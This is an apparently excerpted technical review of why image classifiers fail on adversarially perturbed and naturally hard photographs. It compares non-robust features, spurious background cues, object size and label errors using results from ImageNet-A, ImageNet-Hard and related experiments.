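$$\hat a_i=a_i+\sum_{j\neq i}a_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)$$

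The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because its terms have mixed signs and most features are absent from any one picture. An attacker can change many of the a_j slightly, each in the direction that raises the sum, until the network strongly detects a dog in a picture without one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) found that small artificial networks were more vulnerable to attack when they had more superposition. Perturbations would transfer if networks trained on similar data packed their features in similar ways.

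The shifted-label experiment is hard to explain if the attacked features are all robust and sensible and the errors come only from how the network packs them together. If a perturbation towards "deer" consisted only of unrelated features that interfere with "deer", a new network trained on it would learn to associate those features with deer and would gain little accuracy on real deer. The 43.7% accuracy means that at least part of the perturbation must predict the class in ordinary pictures. Interference could still contribute to the rest, and it might explain some of the errors that only networks of the same design share.

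Shared useful features are therefore the best-supported explanation for transfer between supervised networks of similar design at budgets near 8/255. They explain transfer between different designs much less completely. Transfer between such networks drops sharply even when they learned from the same photographs, and shared features can explain this only if each design learns its own selection of the available features. Nobody can yet compare two networks' selections directly, because the experiments with relabelled pictures measure how much a network learned from such features without identifying them.

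## Do the same features make models fail on hard photographs?

Tests mostly count against the idea that shared non-robust features also explain why hard photographs transfer. The idea is that some photographs happen to contain a faint pattern that models link to a wrong label. Hard photographs do expose misleading patterns that models have learned, but many are large enough to see, and some failures have more to do with small or half-hidden objects.

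### One explanation for both kinds of failure

In 2019, two researchers commenting on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues argued that its hypothesis was a special case of a broader one. The broader hypothesis is that a model learns whatever statistics of its training data predict the label, including ones that have little to do with the object, and fails when those statistics change. An adversarial perturbation is the worst case of such a change because an attacker picks it to do the most damage, and an unusual photograph is a milder case.

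Their main evidence concerned high-frequency content, the finest detail in a picture. They described networks trained and tested on ImageNet photographs filtered to keep only this detail. The filtered pictures look plain grey to a person, but the networks still labelled 50% of them correctly. The commentators wanted researchers to study many kinds of change, not only small perturbations. They noted that adversarial training had lowered accuracy on artificially fogged pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%.

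Engstrom and colleagues, replying for the original team, welcomed the high-frequency result as further evidence that models use any predictive feature, whether or not people can understand it. They also agreed that models should withstand much more than small perturbations. But they disputed that the field had already accepted their conclusion. They wrote that most researchers had seen sensitivity to noise as a flaw that better models would lose, not as a result of learning features that predict the label.

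The broad claim that both kinds of failure come from superficial statistics is easy to accept because it rules out little. The two could still come from different statistics. For example, a model might misread a photograph because of the planks behind the object, and a perturbed picture because of fine grain that nobody can see. The claim that the same features cause both failures is stronger, and experiments can test its predictions.

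### Spurious cues and non-robust features

A spurious cue correlates with a label but is not part of the object, whereas a non-robust feature is one that a small perturbation can reverse. A cue can have either property without the other, although people often treat them as the same.

| | A small perturbation leaves it intact | A small perturbation can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the object | the outline of a fox | a faint texture in its fur |
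| Not part of the object | planks behind a nail | a faint trace of the camera that took most pictures of one class |

The examples in the right-hand column are invented, since nobody has a list of the non-robust features that networks use. The table classifies patterns in the picture, not a network's response to them. A perturbation of 8/255 can't turn planks into sky, but it may well stop a network from detecting the planks.

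Most of the failures that Hendrycks and colleagues describe in ImageNet-A belong in the left-hand column. Several involve backgrounds or nearby objects, which are spurious but plainly visible cues. Networks associate wood with nails, for example, because photographs of nails often show wood. They also associate feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, dumpsters with garbage trucks and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys.

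Other errors come from patterns that belong to the predicted object but aren't enough to identify it. Thick vertical and horizontal bars often lead to "rocking chair", many thin lines to "harvestman" (a long-legged relative of spiders), and shadows on the ground to "sundial". A network labelled one candle "jack-o'-lantern" with 99.94% confidence, although the photograph showed no pumpkin or carved face. It labelled a dragonfly "banana", presumably because of a yellow shovel nearby. Some experimental evidence supports the role of colour in the "banana" error, because a photograph with that label got the correct one when its colours were altered. The alteration was visible, so this result doesn't suggest a non-robust feature.

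An alligator filmed while swimming is the best candidate for the right-hand column of the table. The predicted label jumped between unrelated classes from frame to frame, including "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". One would expect this if the prediction depended on fragile patterns. But even a slight movement of the alligator can change many pixels by far more than 8/255, so the frames don't show that a small perturbation would have the same effect. Photographs with fog, poor focus or plants in front of the object don't fit the table, because they may contain too little evidence for the right label and none for a wrong one.

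Hendrycks and colleagues identified these causes mainly by looking at examples, and do not report how common each is. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), Li, Li and colleagues roughly estimated how often backgrounds were responsible. They drew 100 photographs at random from ImageNet-A and used Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that contributed most to a network's prediction. A ResNeXt-50 misclassified 94 of them, and in about 70% of those cases the highlighted region did not overlap the object. For instance, it labelled a stingray "volcano" based on the ground around it.

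That count may exaggerate how often backgrounds mislead. In another of their examples, the network labelled a snake on stony ground "stone wall", which is a fair description of part of the picture. A network that cannot recognise a half-hidden snake has to base its answer on the rest of the picture, so the background would be highlighted even if it was not the reason the network missed the snake.

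### Does adversarial training help on hard photographs?

If non-robust features caused most failures on hard photographs, an adversarially trained network, which relies on them less, should do much better on ImageNet-A.

In their 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues found that an adversarially trained model did slightly worse on the hard photographs than an ordinary ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of the 7,500 photographs correctly (about 163), and the adversarially trained model 1.68% (about 126). For the paper's 2019 version, they had trained ResNeXt-50s on only the 200 classes of ImageNet-A, with perturbations whose maximum size varied at random between 0 and 8/255. In that setup, PGD training raised accuracy on the hard photographs slightly from 1.31%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 89.22% to 81.88%.

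That loss of ordinary accuracy makes both results hard to interpret. Taori and colleagues found that any network less accurate than a ResNet-50 scores close to chance on ImageNet-A, so a benefit from dropping fragile features could easily fail to show up in the scores. A fairer test would use a form of adversarial training that doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy. Li and colleagues list scores for one candidate, AdvProp, which adds perturbed pictures to the ordinary training pictures. EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, scored 38.09% on ImageNet-A without AdvProp and 44.70% with it. This gain of 6.6 points is the best evidence in these experiments that sensitivity to perturbations and failure on hard photographs share some cause. But AdvProp improves classifiers generally, and any general improvement tends to raise scores on ImageNet-A.

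Adversarial training can also do harm by replacing fragile cues with spurious ones. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain why with a linear model that predicts a number Y from features X using weights θ. If an attacker may change the features by δ, the largest squared error the attacker can cause is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\left(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\right)^2=\left(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

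The attack therefore adds a penalty that depends on the size of the weights. The penalty uses the Euclidean length of the weights if the budget caps the Euclidean length of the change, and the sum of their absolute values if the budget caps the change to each feature separately.

Suppose that in training a core feature and a spurious one both equal the label, which is +1 or −1. A model with a weight of 1 on the core feature would then make the same predictions as one with a weight of 0.5 on each. But splitting the weight reduces the Euclidean length of the weight vector from 1 to 0.71, so training against Euclidean attacks favours the split. In a later photograph where the spurious feature has the wrong sign, the split model's output is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which favours neither class.

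Splitting the weight between the two features doesn't reduce the penalty when the budget caps each feature separately, because the absolute weights still add up to 1. Relying on the spurious feature reduces the penalty only if that feature takes larger values than the core one. If its values were +3 and −3, a weight of one third on it alone would give the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the core feature, with a third of the penalty. A background that fills most of a photograph may be such a feature.

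Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten against each kind of budget. One test used ImageNet-9, which pastes objects onto new backgrounds from either the same class or a random one. The drop in accuracy from same-class to random backgrounds measures how much a model relies on the background. This drop was larger than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten ResNets trained against Euclidean attacks, but for only five of the ten trained against attacks that cap the change to each pixel value. In the most extreme case they give, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy on random backgrounds, while an ordinary one lost 9.7%.

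The researchers found a similar pattern in real photographs. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual places and positions, and adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy on it than their lower accuracy on ordinary images would predict. They showed no such extra loss on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other distortions without changing the background. ImageNet-A has many unusual backgrounds, so relying more on backgrounds could cancel any gain these networks get from using fewer fragile features.

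Another experiment, by Moayeri and colleagues, directly separates spurious cues from non-robust ones. They gave most CIFAR-10 pictures from five classes a slight red tint and most from the other five a slight green tint. This spurious cue made the networks more robust to perturbations. Those trained with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack, provided the test pictures had the same tints.

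### Errors that survive adversarial training

ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong, so it cannot be used to measure how much the errors of ordinary and adversarially trained networks overlap in general. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports counts of this overlap for the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The table compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to resist changes of up to 4 intensity levels per pixel value.

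| | Adversarially trained network right | Adversarially trained network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network right | 30,125 | 7,948 |
| Ordinary network wrong | 1,812 | 10,115 |

Of the 11,927 photographs that fool the ordinary network, 10,115 also fool the adversarially trained one, a transfer rate of 85%. The adversarially trained network misclassifies 36% of all the photographs, so the score S for transfer beyond that baseline is 0.76. By contrast, in Wang and colleagues' tests at 4/255, perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained one on only 0.4% of photographs.

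This is strong evidence that most natural errors don't depend on features that a change of 4/255 can reverse. Wrong labels in the dataset explain only a little of the overlap. Meding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of the validation photographs, or roughly 3,000, are mislabelled. Even if all of those fooled both networks, the transfer rate for the remaining errors would still be about 80%. A network that avoids fragile features might sometimes fail on the same photograph for a different reason, but that would have to happen very often to produce so much overlap.

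Zhang and colleagues focus on photographs that the ordinary network gets wrong but an adversarially trained network gets right. These make up 3.1% to 5.3% of the total, depending on which adversarially trained network is used for comparison. They attribute the errors to "natural jammers", non-robust features that happen to favour a wrong label in an unmodified photograph. Such features would be the closest natural equivalent of an adversarial perturbation.

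But two ordinary networks also disagree about many photographs. Meding and colleagues found a kappa of about 0.7 between ResNet-18s that differed only in small details of training. If the same held for ResNet-50s, a second ordinary network would correctly classify about 23% of the photographs that the first one got wrong. The adversarially trained network in the table correctly classifies 15% of them, and the one that Zhang and colleagues used for most of their experiments correctly classifies 18%. We can therefore explain these numbers without assuming that adversarial training removes a special kind of error.

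Further experiments started with the 2,140 photographs that only the ordinary ResNet-50 got wrong in the main comparison. After a filter removed the finest detail, the network labelled 31.8% of them correctly. The same filter lowered its accuracy to 85.1% on photographs that both networks had originally got right. So fine detail contributed to many of the errors, as the hypothesis predicts.

It is less clear that the detail itself was misleading, because many of these photographs may have been borderline cases where almost any change could alter the network's answer. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was only about 52%. Cropping 2% from the edge and resizing removed 738 of the 2,140 photographs from the group and added 873 others. A useful control would be to apply the filter to photographs that one ordinary network gets wrong and a second one gets right. If it restored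 about 30% of those as well, the result would not depend on adversarial training.

Zhang and colleagues also combined the fine detail of a misclassified photograph with the coarse content of one that both networks got right. The combined picture received the first photograph's wrong label only 0.17% of the time. When they recombined a misclassified photograph's own detail and coarse content, the wrong label returned 99.9% of the time. The detail therefore misleads the network only alongside the rest of its own photograph, and they conclude that it must line up with particular shapes there. By contrast, the patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled pictures had to recur across thousands of pictures for a new network to learn from them.

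Even if natural jammers exist, they would explain little of the transfer between different architectures. Zhang and colleagues divided the number of photographs that affected both of two architectures by the number that affected either, and the result was typically below 0.15. If each architecture was affected by the same number of photographs, at most about 26% of those that affected one also affected the other. This is much lower than the transfer rates for natural errors in general, which hardly change with the architecture. It is closer to the 15% that Hwang and colleagues found for perturbations between architectures. However, random differences between networks would also reduce the overlap.

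### Does different training data help?

Nearly all the networks that failed on ImageNet-A in 2021 had been trained on the same 1.28 million photographs. If misleading patterns in those photographs cause the shared errors, networks trained on other pictures should make fewer of them.

Hendrycks and colleagues tried three changes of data with a ResNet-50, starting from the retrained network's 2.17%.

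| Training data | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 2.17 |
| Places365, then ImageNet | 1.56 |
| ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 11.41 |
| ImageNet, then 80% of ImageNet-A (tested on the other 20%) | below 2 |

Places365 is a dataset of scene images, such as kitchens and beaches. Networks trained on it reportedly develop more detectors for whole objects and fewer for texture, so Hendrycks and colleagues expected different errors. But they then trained the network on ImageNet before testing it, which could have taught it the usual cues. The result shows that starting with different data is not enough to change the errors. It does not show whether a network trained without ImageNet would make the same ones.

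Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, the full ImageNet collection and about ten times the size of the usual training set, raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by 9 points. A greater variety of pictures may weaken chance associations between objects and backgrounds. But the larger collection probably also raised ordinary accuracy. Above the ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy, each extra point goes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A, so a gain of little more than one point might account for the whole improvement.

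Most surprisingly, a network trained on 6,000 of the hard photographs with correct labels still classified fewer than 2% of the remaining ones correctly, and its five best guesses included the right label less than 5% of the time. If a few shared misconceptions caused most of the errors, this training should have removed some of them. The result suggests that the errors have many separate causes, partly because the filter limited how often any one confusion could appear. The network also had only about 30 new photographs per class to learn from.

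Altering the ImageNet photographs gave mixed results too. To make a network rely more on shape, one method replaced their textures with those of paintings, but this raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 points. CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, raised accuracy to 7.3%. It puts pieces of objects in unfamiliar surroundings, which might make the network associate objects less with their usual backgrounds, but nobody tested whether this is why it helps.

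The CLIP-type models of 2025 are the strongest evidence that training data matters. They learned from billions of captioned pictures and classify about nine in ten of the hard photographs correctly. But they are also much larger than a ResNet-50, and SigLIP-B, a small model trained on similar data, still fails on more than half. Different data therefore seems to help most when the network is also large.

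Models of this kind still rely to some extent on spurious cues. *SpurLens* (2025) looked for cues that affect whether multimodal language models recognise objects from 100 ImageNet classes. For American alligators, the largest accuracy gap associated with a cue was 24.7 points for Llama 3.2 (lily pads), 17.3 for GPT-4o-mini (water) and 4.0 for Qwen2-VL (turtles). Each class had 32 candidate cues, and picking the largest of many noisy measurements exaggerates its size. Still, water affected two separately built models, GPT-4o-mini and LLaVA 1.6, in the same way.

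### Small objects and unusual backgrounds

Photographs in ImageNet-A often show a small object in a large, busy scene. That alone might make them hard for every network, because a classifier usually shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it. This leaves few pixels for a fox that fills a twentieth of the picture.

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *ImageNet-Hard* by enlarging the photographs and cropping to the centre. A ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 0.09% to 14.58%. Some of that gain was inevitable, because the photographs had been selected for fooling a ResNet-50 at the usual scale, and reframing them can change its predictions. The vision transformer ViT-B/32 is a better test because it was not used to select the photographs. Its accuracy rose from 9.64% to 24.69%, a larger gain than the ResNet-50 got from any change of training data.

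They also gave each network 36 different crops of each photograph and counted the photograph as correct if any crop produced the right label. The ResNet-50 reached 55.68% this way, while random guessing would give about 18%, so a suitable crop is often enough for it to produce the right label. (With 324 crops it reached 66.68%, but random guessing would also score higher with that many tries.) CLIP reached 97.16% with 36 crops. This gap suggests that finding the object is only part of the difficulty, since the ResNet-50 is still wrong on over 40% of the photographs even with good framing.

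Results from object detectors, which learn to find objects before labelling them, are similar. Li and colleagues trained a detector built on a ResNeXt-101, and it scored 22.31% on ImageNet-A, compared with 7.43% for the ResNeXt-101 alone on pictures of the same size. They then cropped the objects by hand to make a new set, ImageNet-A-Plus. Classifiers still did far worse than people on it, so something about the objects themselves, such as their pose or lighting, must also make them hard to classify.

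Zooming and cropping enlarge the object and remove background at the same time, so they can't show whether a model failed because the object was small or because the background was misleading. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, varied object size and background separately. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes with generated background, and pasted each object back at several sizes, either on its own background or on one from another photograph. The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy with the object in the centre of a picture 224 pixels wide. The same model scored 76.13% on unaltered photographs.

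| Object width (pixels) | Share of picture (%) | Own background (%) | Random background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 25 | 65.87 | 46.58 |
| 84 | 14 | 56.46 | 28.44 |
| 56 | 6 | 38.62 | 8.71 |

Object size and background both affect accuracy, and a small object and a random background each make the other's effect worse. On random backgrounds, the network kept 71% of the accuracy it had on the object's own background when the object was large, but only 23% when it was small. Moving the small object into a corner lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 7.03% on random backgrounds. The pasted objects are rectangles with visible edges, which may confuse a network in ways that real photographs do not.

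A vision transformer trained first as part of CLIP and then on ImageNet behaved almost identically, with accuracy falling from 44.78% to 7.15% for the smallest objects. This is consistent with hard photographs fooling models of every family. A network of any design has to label a small object from little evidence, and networks trained on ImageNet have probably learned many of the same associations between objects and backgrounds. Adversarial perturbations usually start from photographs that are easy for the models, so they lack this common source of difficulty.

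Training can also reduce reliance on backgrounds. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) swapped backgrounds between pictures during training without labels. This raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 67.7% to 69.5%, so the network did not need the discarded background cues. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) instead masks irrelevant background when a model makes its prediction. In its examples with swapped backgrounds, the masked model correctly classifies images that the original model gets wrong, but those examples were chosen to show this.

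### Failures that better framing does not fix

If zooming explained all the failures, photographs that stay hard after zooming should be rare and have little in common. Taesiri and colleagues built the test set ImageNet-Hard from such pictures. They took seven ImageNet-related collections, including ImageNet-A, and kept the pictures that a large CLIP model misclassified in all 324 crops. Besides photographs, the set contains sketches, artistic renditions and artificially corrupted pictures.

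These images also fool other classifiers. A ResNet-50 misclassifies 85% of them and AlexNet 93%. All 68 models that Taesiri and colleagues tested from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, fail on more than 84%. The best model, EfficientNet-L2, fails on 61% even though it takes images 800 pixels wide. A strict filter would produce high failure rates whatever made the images hard, but bad framing cannot be the main cause here.

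One study used GPT-3.5 to sort EfficientNet-L2's errors by how closely the wrong label was related to the right one. About 39% of the errors confused related things, such as a bucket and a barrel, and 61% confused unrelated things, such as a llama and a plectrum. The unrelated errors often involved abstract pictures or objects in unusual poses or forms. Misleading cues may explain some of these errors, but a model can also give an unrelated label because it recognises nothing in the picture.

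Other errors come from the labels. Taesiri and colleagues discarded 295 obviously unusable pictures, and reviewers then rejected the labels of 2,280 (17%) of the remaining 13,630. Taesiri and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of the labels in the finished set are still wrong or doubtful. Such errors inflate the transfer rate, and they matter more as models improve. If all the pictures with wrong or doubtful labels fooled both networks, they would account for about 17% of the ResNet-50's failures and 24% of EfficientNet-L2's.
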